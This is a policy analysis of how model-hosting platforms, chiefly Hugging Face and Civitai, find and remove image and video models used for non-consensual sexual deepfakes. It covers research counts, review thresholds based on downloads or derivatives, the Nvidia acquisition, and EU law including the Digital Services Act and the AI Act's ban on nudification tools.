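Civitai's ban on models of real people is the best-documented case of a platform removing files on a large scale. Civitai announced the ban in May 2025 and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save them. At least 50,000 models of real people disappeared from Civitai, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich that 404 Media drew on.

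The two researchers had recorded each deleted model's name, old address and hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. 404 Media's reporter found the more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face by entering these records into the archive site built by Civitai's users. The copies had generic names, so a search for a celebrity would not have found them.

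If Civitai had shared its list of hashes, Hugging Face could have compared it with new uploads and caught the exact copies without anyone looking at an image. This would have missed altered files, but 404 Media describes people uploading in batches with a shared program, so much of that material was probably unaltered.

Transformer checked again about a week after 404 Media's report and found the models still on Hugging Face. One, made for sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness, had been there for almost five months, so it was uploaded before Civitai's ban. Shortly before publishing, the journalists sent Hugging Face links to all the models they had reviewed, and the company removed some. In a brief further search, the journalists found many more from the same uploaders that were clearly intended for deepfake pornography. Hugging Face's spokeswoman said the team was "always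 working on identifying content" that broke the rules, but did not say whether it searched for such models itself or waited for reports.

Once the company had the addresses, it could have checked those accounts' other uploads. A complaint about one file is also evidence about its uploader, and Transformer found that a few users were responsible for much of the material.

### Video models and the choice of base model

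*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines which open models people use to make sexual videos. The researchers selected ten families of open-weight video generators, each including a model with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month to 8 October 2025. They counted search results for each family in three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means that a family appears more in sexual material than its general popularity would predict.

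They name four families as disproportionately used for sexual content. These are the ratios:

| Model family | Reddit searches | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, is above 1 throughout. The other three are above 1 in some places but not in others. The evidence that a few model families dominate is stronger, since Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for about 86 per cent of the results in the sexual forums. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for sexual content in general is a fair guide to how much it is used for NCII, which nobody has measured directly.

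They also compared three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, the developer, filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but apparently not for version 1 or the later SDXL. Civitai lists 37,075 derivatives of version 1 tagged as sexual, 19,015 of SDXL and only 186 of version 2. The 200-fold gap between versions 1 and 2 partly reflects version 2's lower popularity, since people also made far fewer ordinary derivatives of it. There were 0.49 sexual derivatives for every ordinary one for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, a difference of about two and a half times. Some users abandoned version 2 because it was bad at sexual images, so part of the drop in its popularity may itself be an effect of the filter.

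This means that a small number of base models underlie much of the material, and a few hosting sites distribute most of the derivatives. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms associated with abusive imagery. They acknowledge that a term in a name does not prove what a model is for, and some of the terms are ordinary words, so the count is a poor measure of how many of the models are abusive.

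They also answer the objection that removing models is pointless once the files are in circulation. They compare removal with action against piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined users could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy a legal product instead. But they note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who are more likely to give up when a tool becomes harder to find.

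### Harmful image models on eight hubs

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), published in September 2026, is the widest count so far. It counts text-to-image models whose own pages advertise a service that at least one of seven hosting platforms prohibits or restricts. The researchers used 99 keywords to search those platforms and an archive site, then had GPT-5 classify the results from their descriptions. Of 42,906 candidates, 23,947 met the definition.

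Wang and colleagues' total counts each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. Their definition also covers much legal content, because some hubs restrict all nudity. About three-quarters of the models are for sexual or nude images and 38 per cent are for copyrighted characters and the like, with some in both groups. The models closest to the harms discussed here are fewer, with 935 reproducing a real person's likeness and 1,105 placing minors in sexual contexts. GPT-5 classified the models, and two human experts checked a sample of 500 classifications. About one in eight of the harmful labels was wrong, and GPT-5 missed about 6 per cent of the labels it should have given. The count leaves out models that hide their purpose, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

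Wang and colleagues compared 170 of the specialised models with 18 of the base models they came from, using another AI model to score the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts for the kind of content the specialised models advertised, those models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. Removing a derivative that makes generic sexual or violent images therefore takes away little that the base model cannot already do. Removing an adapter for a private individual's face has more effect, because the base model is unlikely to know what that person looks like.

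The study's main contribution is to trace copies of models across sites. About 41 per cent of the models were copies that the hosting platforms themselves had taken from other sites to enlarge their own collections. So a victim who gets a model removed from one site may find it on another that never received a complaint. The archive site listed 997 models that Civitai had already removed, 12 per cent of the archive's models and about 4 per cent of the total.

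New uploads to the archive site jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules and some weeks before it announced the ban on real people. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have moved there in response. But the site indexes models from elsewhere, so its operators may have imported a large batch that day. On Civitai itself, the number of new Monets barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most Monets are not models of real people, so these counts don't show whether the later ban worked.

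The count includes only 621 models on Hugging Face, but the platform plays a larger role because the archive site stores files there. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Four-fifths of these repositories had no model card or an empty one, so a keyword search would have missed most of them. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, few enough for a moderation team to review by hand.

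They recommend that platforms share hashes of the models they remove and track mirrored copies. This would have helped with the Civitai files if the participating sites had agreed on what to remove. The archive site publishes no content policy, so it would be unlikely to join. Hugging Face stores many of the files, and its policy already covers the worst of them.

### Acting on tools and acting on files

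AI Forensics tested directly what a visitor to Hugging Face can do to a photograph, and the platform could repeat the test whenever an author changes a Space. The studies of model files count the models on offer and sometimes their downloads, but not the images people make with them. They are better at showing who distributes the models and where the copies are, which a platform needs to know before it removes a file.

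Running a tool centrally does not by itself prevent abuse. Kamachee and colleagues cite Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers and which produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour around the turn of 2026.

Many models on the hosting platforms can also be used through other companies' services. Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the models they studied were also offered by two companies that run models for customers over the internet. Runware offered all but two of them. Neither company publishes usage figures for these models. If Civitai deleted one of them, Runware's copy could keep producing images until Runware switched it off.

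## Should the most widely used models be held to a stricter standard?

Nobody can examine three million models by hand, so a platform that wants to do more than answer complaints has to choose which ones to examine. It could examine the most widely used models more strictly than the rest. The Partnership on AI does not recommend this, and leaves open which models should be reviewed before upload.

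The Partnership's separate guidance for developers does set a threshold based on capability. It recommends that "frontier and paradigm-shifting models", such as systems that can act directly in the world, start with restricted access. The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on computing power. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model automatically counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured which open models people download and called for continuous monitoring of the market, but did not propose stricter review of the most downloaded models.

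The argument for a threshold based on use has four premises:

1. A small number of models accounts for most use.
2. Those models are also the base of many derivatives, so a fault in one of them spreads.
3. A platform can review a few models well, though it cannot do so for millions.
4. A review changes what people go on to do with the model.

The argument could survive without the claim about derivatives, but it needs the other three.

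### How concentrated downloads are

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for the company. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. They then listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models recur, so the lists contain only 2,875 different ones. These models, about one in 650 of those on the site, received 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

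Hugging Face (2026), in a post on the state of open models, attributed the same 49.6 per cent to just 200 models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeated the claim. The identical percentage suggests that someone mistook the weekly lists of 200 for a single list.

Even so, a few hundred models may well account for about half of the downloads in a given month. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, the blogger Friedman looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 received 53.4 per cent of that group's downloads, and the top 500 received 79.1 per cent. This is one person's count and leaves out the other three million models, but the analyst firm theCUBE Research reports a similar concentration across the whole site, with 1.5 per cent of repositories receiving 99.2 per cent of downloads.

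Downloads are therefore highly concentrated, but they are only a rough guide to use. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its automatic tests, although hardly anybody uses that model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, adds that bots and repeated downloads inflate the counts, particularly for small models. The counts understate use when a cloud company downloads a large model once and serves thousands of customers from its copy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope. *The ATOM Report* nevertheless found that all the available usage data correlated strongly with Hugging Face's download counts. The counts are probably good enough to tell a popular model from an obscure one, but too crude to rank two popular models.

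Many of the most downloaded models are also unlikely sources of the harms discussed so far. In Friedman's snapshot, the leader was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. It had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 per cent of his sample. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images. A platform that reviewed models strictly by downloads would therefore start with a tool used for moderation. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of leading models, about 32 per cent of the downloads in 2025 went to models that encode or classify text and images rather than generate them.

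### Whether popular models are the ones people build on

Derivatives are also concentrated, but around a different set of models. Laufer and colleagues found that the image generator FLUX.1 dev had the most direct derivatives. It gets roughly 620,000 downloads a month, about 0.02 per cent of the total for Friedman's 3,000 models if he also used monthly counts. A platform that reviewed only the few hundred most downloaded models might therefore miss it.

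Among language models, Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448 by the summer, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. But Qwen includes many models of different sizes, so a single review would not necessarily cover all 151,448 derivatives.

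A derivative can inherit faults from its base model, but its maker can also add new ones. A base model that can produce sexual images usually passes that ability on, as the comparison of Stable Diffusion versions suggests. The Open Source Initiative makes the same point about models released without their data and code, where "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". But a review of the base model would not find faults that a derivative's maker adds, such as the ability to depict a particular woman.

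Some downloads of a base model may also be counted under other accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that repackage other people's models in more convenient formats received over 22 per cent of recent downloads. One of the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025 was a repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, which belongs to the family of video models that people use disproportionately for sexual content. A platform that counted only downloads from Alibaba's own page would underestimate how widely people use the model. Longpre and colleagues correct for this in some of their analyses by crediting a derivative's downloads to its base model, and a platform could do the same.

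### What the reviews would cost

Suppose a proper review takes 8 hours, a figure invented for comparison. Reviewing the 1,000 most used models would take 8,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. Reviewing 2.9 million models would take 23.2 million hours, or about 14,500 people working for a year. By theCUBE Research's figures, the site also added over half a million models between January and August 2026, which would take over 4 million more hours to review.

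The short list would also change slowly enough for a small team to keep up. If the weekly lists of 200 models contained 2,875 different models over 265 weeks, about ten new ones appeared each week on average. Reviewing them at 8 hours each would take two people working full time. The number might be higher today, since some old models stay on the lists only because automatic software keeps downloading them, and new versions of a listed model would need a review too.

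An 8-hour review is long enough to repeat AI Forensics' undressing test on an image editor, but far too short to find out whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, which requires specialists and probably weeks of testing. If each review took 400 hours, the top 1,000 models would need 400,000 hours, or 250 people. A platform could still do that for 20 or 30 models, and for many of these it could rely on other people's tests, such as the evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Longpre and colleagues mention. A platform can therefore review many hundreds of models well if the tests are simple, but only a few dozen if they are demanding.

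Reviews also need to be quick, because Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If the platform waited for a model to reach a million downloads and then took a month to review it, most of the people who wanted the model would already have it. If a new version belongs to an already popular family, the platform could reasonably assume that it will reach the threshold and start the review on the day of release.

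### Whether a review would change anything

This is the weakest premise. A review has no effect unless the platform acts on the result, and the most obvious action, removal, doesn't affect people who already have the files, which for a popular model is many people. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, were among the ten most downloaded models created on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, one of them labelled as an archive. Together they accounted for 3.5 per cent of the downloads of that year's models. Evidently, people will re-upload an old model they like, and many others will download it.

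Users and developers can also move to another platform, as Civitai's users did after it banned models of real people. A developer who objected to a review on Hugging Face could publish on ModelScope. But a company that wants its model noticed has a strong reason to stay on Hugging Face, which has 18 million registered developers. Someone with an adapter for making abusive images does not need that audience and would lose little by moving. So a stricter standard has the most influence over well-known developers, who have a reputation to protect and are usually working on another model.

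For such developers, measures milder than removal, such as gating or a required filter for hosted inference, could be useful. Developers already accept some gating, since gated models made up 3.6 per cent of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined. A review of one version could also influence the next version before anyone downloads it. This is probably the most valuable effect, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, and there is little evidence yet of how often developers would cooperate.

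### Harmful models that few people use

The main objection to a threshold based on use is that it directs attention away from some of the worst models. An adapter that reproduces a schoolgirl's face may be downloaded only a dozen times, all by boys in her class, and still harm her as much as a model downloaded a million times. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. A popularity threshold would miss these models, but most of them are harmless, so giving them full reviews would waste almost all of the effort.

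A platform can meet this objection by using different methods for each kind of model. Name searches, shared hashes and checks of an uploader's other files take little work and are effective however popular a model is. The platform can then reserve longer reviews for widely used general-purpose models, whose risks can't be identified from names and hashes. The objection is therefore a reason not to review popular models instead of policing the rest, but it isn't a reason against doing both. It also helps a platform decide which to fund first if money is short. For NCII, I think quick checks of obscure uploads would probably prevent more harm per hour of work than a long review of a famous language model.

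A second objection is that popular general models are dual-use, meaning the same abilities serve good and bad purposes, and that researchers have already studied them closely. A platform's review might add little to what hundreds of outsiders know, and restricting the model would hurt many legitimate users. This is a good argument against removing general models, but a less convincing one against testing them, because outsiders study some properties far more than others. For example, it took a small non-profit to report publicly what Hugging Face's top-ranked image editors would do. Outside study is also becoming harder. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from about 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

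### Four possible thresholds

A platform could identify its most used models by counting downloads, derivatives, or the requests it handles itself. It could also ignore popularity and apply the stricter standard based on what a model can do.

| Threshold | Models it would select | Models it would miss | Who can check the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Popular models of every kind, including search tools and classifiers | Models that spread through repackaged copies, or that cloud companies download once and serve to many | The platform; outsiders see only a rougher 30-day count |
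| Number of derivatives | Base models such as FLUX.1 dev | Popular models that few people modify, and base models that derivative makers do not declare | Anyone, from the links on model pages |
| Hosted use | Models that people run through the platform | Models that people mostly run at home or on other services | The platform and its partners |
| Dangerous capability | Models that could cause severe harm, however few people use them | Models that cause everyday abuse, unless the tests include it | Whoever runs the tests |

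Downloads are the easiest measure of use to count, but also the easiest to distort. A fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face shows that a model can have a high count without deserving its apparent standing. An uploader could also avoid review by splitting downloads among several pages. The platform could reduce both problems by counting only one download per user per day and combining the downloads of all copies of a model, as Longpre and colleagues did.

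Hosted use lets the platform act at once on what it finds. The Partnership on AI notes that platforms where users can run models on the host's site may be able to monitor use much as application developers do. Hosted use also involves fewer models. Laufer and colleagues found that only about 6 per cent of models were available through Hugging Face's interface without local hosting. For NCII, a threshold based on hosted use would fit the evidence best, since the audits found that the unprotected tools were those that strangers can use without any equipment.

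The number of derivatives is a better guide to which base models deserve early attention, because their developers can still change the next version. Capability matters most where a single misuse could be catastrophic. A model trained on biological sequences might have only a few hundred users, all of them scientists, and still need a more careful review than the most popular chatbot. The platform has to test a model to learn its capabilities, so it needs an easier way to decide which models to test, such as checking the training data or computing power that the developer reports. The Partnership noted in 2024 that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that would weigh against an open release.

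Because these thresholds select very different models, it makes sense to use several. A platform could review any model that passes at least one of them, and test only for the harms associated with that threshold. For example, it could test whether a popular image editor produces sexual images of real people, and whether a specialised scientific model helps with dangerous biology.

### How a stricter duty could pass to derivatives

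If a platform imposes a condition on a base model but not on its derivatives, users can avoid the condition by downloading a derivative. But reviewing every derivative in full would eliminate the time savings. Reviews of the Qwen derivatives alone would take 1.2 million hours at 8 hours each.

For example, Laufer and colleagues traced the whole family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which consists of 147 models in five generations, counting the original. The original has 18 direct derivatives, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the fine-tuned versions have derivatives of their own, and the remaining 128 models descend from these two.

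Suppose, for illustration, that Granite crosses a threshold and the platform finds that it gives dangerous instructions unless an application filters its answers. The platform puts a warning on IBM's page and requires a filter wherever it hosts the model. The 13 quantized versions are essentially the same model, so the platform can apply both conditions to them automatically. The 5 fine-tuned versions are less predictable because, as the Partnership notes, fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the person's aims and methods. The platform could apply the conditions to these too, but lift them if a maker shows that the new version passes the same test. Versions derived from any of these would inherit the conditions of the model they came from, and a merged model would inherit the conditions of each of its parents.

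Reviewing all 147 models in full, at 8 hours each, would take 1,176 hours. If the platform fully reviewed only IBM's model, ran an automatic test on the other 146 and had someone spend ten minutes on each result, it would need about 32 hours.

The platform would have to attach the conditions to derivatives itself, through the links between models, because it could not rely on derivative makers to pass them on. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that they differed in 15 per cent of pairs, with most changes going to looser licences. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids using them to create pornography, but when a derivative's licence differs, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. Warnings also get lost, since a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's,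 and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing automatically generated text. Some model families have nearly 40 generations, and if the conditions depended on the licence or the model card, many would disappear after a few.

Those links are the weak point because they exist only where uploaders have declared them, and Laufer and colleagues could study only declared links. If declaring a link brings extra conditions, uploaders have a reason not to declare it. The platform could require accurate declarations as a condition of hosting and treat false ones as grounds for removal, but it would still need a way to recognise undeclared derivatives.

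### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Stricter review also gives the platform more power over research and speech. Results can be uneven even when a platform only responds to complaints, as when the singing Xi Jinping was removed while Joe Biden's voice stayed up. A duty to review the leading models would let the platform set the conditions for the models that researchers, companies and satirists use most.

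The platform's owner therefore matters a great deal. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would go on supporting models "from every model builder" and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). In the same announcement, Huang called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face and said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation there (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026). The year before, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. He has called the "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI.

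Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. By late October 2026 the US Department of Justice had begun asking how the purchase would affect competition, including whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. This comes from two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine for large mergers and may lead to nothing. The Indian Express expects scrutiny in Europe as well.

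If the deal goes through, a stricter standard would have Nvidia's subsidiary reviewing both Nvidia's own models and its competitors'. The subsidiary could hurt a rival without banning its model, just by holding it in review for three weeks, since interest peaks right after release. Huang's promises cover access and hardware, and would not obviously prevent such a delay.

A fixed numerical threshold would offer some protection, because the platform could not choose whom to review. Equal deadlines and published results would limit its discretion further, and an outside body could review the owner's own models. But outsiders would also need to be able to check the download counts. Longpre and colleagues needed Hugging Face's internal logs to remove repeated downloads, and the public can see only less precise figures for the past 30 days. Hugging Face would have to publish the corrected counts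 regularly or let an independent auditor see the logs.

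## What the law requires of hosting platforms

A platform that tests its most popular models before anyone complains does more than the law generally demands. Legislators wrote the rules on hosting with posts, pictures and shop listings in mind, and the basic rule works in three steps:

1. A user uploads something illegal. The platform does not know about it and is not liable for it.
2. Someone tells the platform, precisely enough for it to find the item and see what is wrong.
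3. The platform must now act quickly. If it leaves the item up, it loses its protection, and a court can hold it liable if it has broken a law.

In the European Union, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) shields a host from liability for illegal content its users store, as long as the host doesn't know about the content or acts quickly to remove it or disable access once it does. The DSA has applied to every hosting service since February 2024, and its Article 8 forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything they store. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects a platform even after someone has told it about a problem.

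Under Article 7 of the DSA, a European host does not lose its protection from liability just because it voluntarily looks for illegal material. This partly addresses the Partnership on AI's worry that reviewing models before upload would turn a platform into a publisher. But if reviewers find something illegal, the platform knows about it and has to act.

### Whether a model can be illegal content

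The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, "in itself or in relation to an activity". A file of model weights is information, so it can be illegal content under this definition. Identifying a law that the file breaks is harder, and the answer depends on whether a court treats the model as content or as a tool.

In November 2025 two courts reached different conclusions on whether AI models contain copies of their training data. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics a language model had memorised were copies inside the model. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. Both are first-instance copyright rulings, and they may be compatible, since the language model reproduced the lyrics in response to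 simple prompts.

Data protection law offers a better argument against an adapter that reproduces a real person. In a December 2024 opinion on when models count as anonymous, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it cannot be anonymous. An adapter trained on 20 photographs of a woman's face mimics her likeness in the same way. If it contains her personal data, the uploader needs a legal ground to publish it, and it is hard to think of one for an adapter meant for sexual images of a private person. An adapter of a politician made for satire has a better defence.

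Treating the model as a tool works only where a law prohibits the tool, and most criminal laws in this area concern images. Loupia reports that in France, anyone who distributes a sexual montage without consent faces up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 if it appears online, but that the law does not necessarily apply to the host of the generator. National laws also differ. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch noted in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that all online services must act against sexualised deepfakes in countries where these are illegal, but that Germany did not yet have a separate offence.

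### The Digital Services Act and model repositories

Under Article 16 of the DSA, a host must let anyone report illegal content electronically and without difficulty. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address, identify the sender (except in reports of child sexual abuse material) and include a statement of good faith. The notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

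An adapter with a woman's name and nude sample images easily meets that test. One with a coded name and no images may not, because somebody has to run it to see what it does, and a general image editor is a harder case still. The evidence packs that Gorwa and Veale proposed would therefore have a legal use as well as a practical one. When someone reports a repository, Hugging Face opens a public discussion. This fits Article 16 poorly, because the person who sends a notice is entitled to a decision and to information on how to challenge it. The company's safety email address may make up for this.

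Article 17 requires a host to give the uploader reasons when it removes content, disables access to it or lowers its ranking, so Hugging Face would have to explain unranking a model as well as deleting it. Article 20 gives uploaders, and complainants whose notices the platform rejected, six months to appeal within the platform for free, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the appeal. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning. This should matter for the few accounts that Transformer's journalists found behind many of the deepfake adapters. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets are exempt from the appeal and suspension rules, so some smaller model hubs may not have to follow them.

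The DSA's heaviest duties, to assess and reduce risks across the whole service, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face does not appear to be on the Commission's list of these platforms. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) treats this threshold as a central weakness, because most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites. It also notes that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. Its evidence comes from a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Others appeared on pages that advertise undressing tools next to their portrait, or in leftover search results, so the figure of 50 is more a measure of exposure than a count of members with manipulated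 images online.

A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may require much more of hosts than the DSA does. In the Russmedia case, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that used a woman's photographs and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025 the Court held that the operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. The operator should have checked before publication whether an advertiser posting such sensitive data was the person shown or had her consent, and it could not use the hosting exemption to avoid data protection law. The operator's terms allowed it to use the advertisements for its own purposes, so the ruling might not cover a model platform with different terms. If courts extend the ruling to adapters, platforms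 would have to review models of real people before publishing them.

### Whether the AI Act covers a host

The AI Act is the EU's law on AI products. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act applies to providers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider develops the system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A platform that stores someone else's model does not meet this definition. It might count as a distributor, but the Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The Act also leaves the DSA's protection for hosts intact.

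Running Spaces puts Hugging Face in a less secure legal position. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. An adapter on its own is therefore probably not a system, but a Space, with a text box and an upload button, almost certainly is. The Space's author would normally be its provider. Hugging Face would be the provider of any Space it built itself, and someone could argue that it shares responsibility for others because it supplies the machines and ranks the results. The Act's definition of a provider weakens that argument, since Hugging Face neither developed those Spaces nor put its name to them. The DSA's protection is also less certain for Spaces, because it covers information that users supply, and a new image computed on the platform's own processors does not fit that description well.

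### The EU ban on nudification tools

The AI Act now prohibits some systems that make sexual images, a ban the Commission had not proposed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council of member state governments and the Parliament each added a version during the 2026 negotiations, and the final text is more detailed than either. The ban became law in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has applied since 2 December 2026.

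The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, for example for police work or safety testing.

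Taken literally, this would prohibit almost every capable image generator. A further paragraph, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes, narrows it. A provider breaks the ban in two situations:

- The intended purpose of the system is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

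A user breaks the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", also excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph at home would therefore be liable only under national criminal law, if at all.

The second situation matters most for image editors. Seven of the nine editors that AI Forensics tested complied with a plain request to undress a woman, so their developers could hardly call the result unforeseeable. A regulator would still need to repeat the test to show that the result is reproducible. The developer of a free hobby Space might also object that it was never placed on the market, because that means supplying a product in the course of a commercial activity.

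The law is harder to apply to open models, because some base models depict a particular person's nude body poorly until a user loads an adapter. Loading an existing adapter takes a few clicks, while training one takes about 15 minutes and some equipment. The law does not specify whether either of these is a "significant technical modification". If neither is, developers of base models could be responsible for what common adapters make possible, but only if their release counts as an AI system.

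The recitals, which explain a law but do not bind anyone, list possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If someone gets round them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The European Union seems to accept that a developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. A Space's author, however, can add an output filter the same day and would have little excuse for not doing so.

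The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, pictures in which nobody is identifiable, edits that do not expose more of the body, or partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts show. The last exception is notable because fake bikini pictures helped cause the outcry over xAI's chatbot Grok that led to the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, mentions a fake bikini picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, that would probably be legal under the new rule.

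The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense.

The ban also affects hosts indirectly. A Space that breaks the ban does not comply with EU law, so it is illegal content under the DSA's definition. Hugging Face would not be the offender, but once someone reported the Space clearly enough, the company would have to disable it or lose its protection from liability. No authority or court has yet confirmed this reading. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

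On the first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such a request does not establish a breach, but it can lead to an investigation and a fine, according to tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*. The Commission did not send a request to Hugging Face.

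National regulators share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and many are not ready. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, and eleven countries had only temporary arrangements. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect. That was too early to judge the ban, but the sites will be worth checking again. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), calls the ban rushed because the AI Act already had a procedure for revising its prohibitions, and notes that companies in the EU can still export prohibited systems.

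### The French referral of Hugging Face

El Haïry, the French children's commissioner, made her referral to the Commission, Arcom and Pharos on 29 July 2026, the day after AI Forensics published its findings. She recalls in Blick's *Après Grok, Hugging Face visé pour ses dérives sur l'IA* that she had also referred Grok to the Commission and helped bring about an investigation.

The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission was examining the study and was ready to take the "necessary and appropriate" measures (Swiss news agency SDA, *Hugging Face: EU will gegen «Entkleidungs-KI» vorgehen*, 2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the Commission pointed to the DSA and to AI Act provisions due to take effect on 2 August. Those provisions gave it powers over developers of general-purpose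 models.

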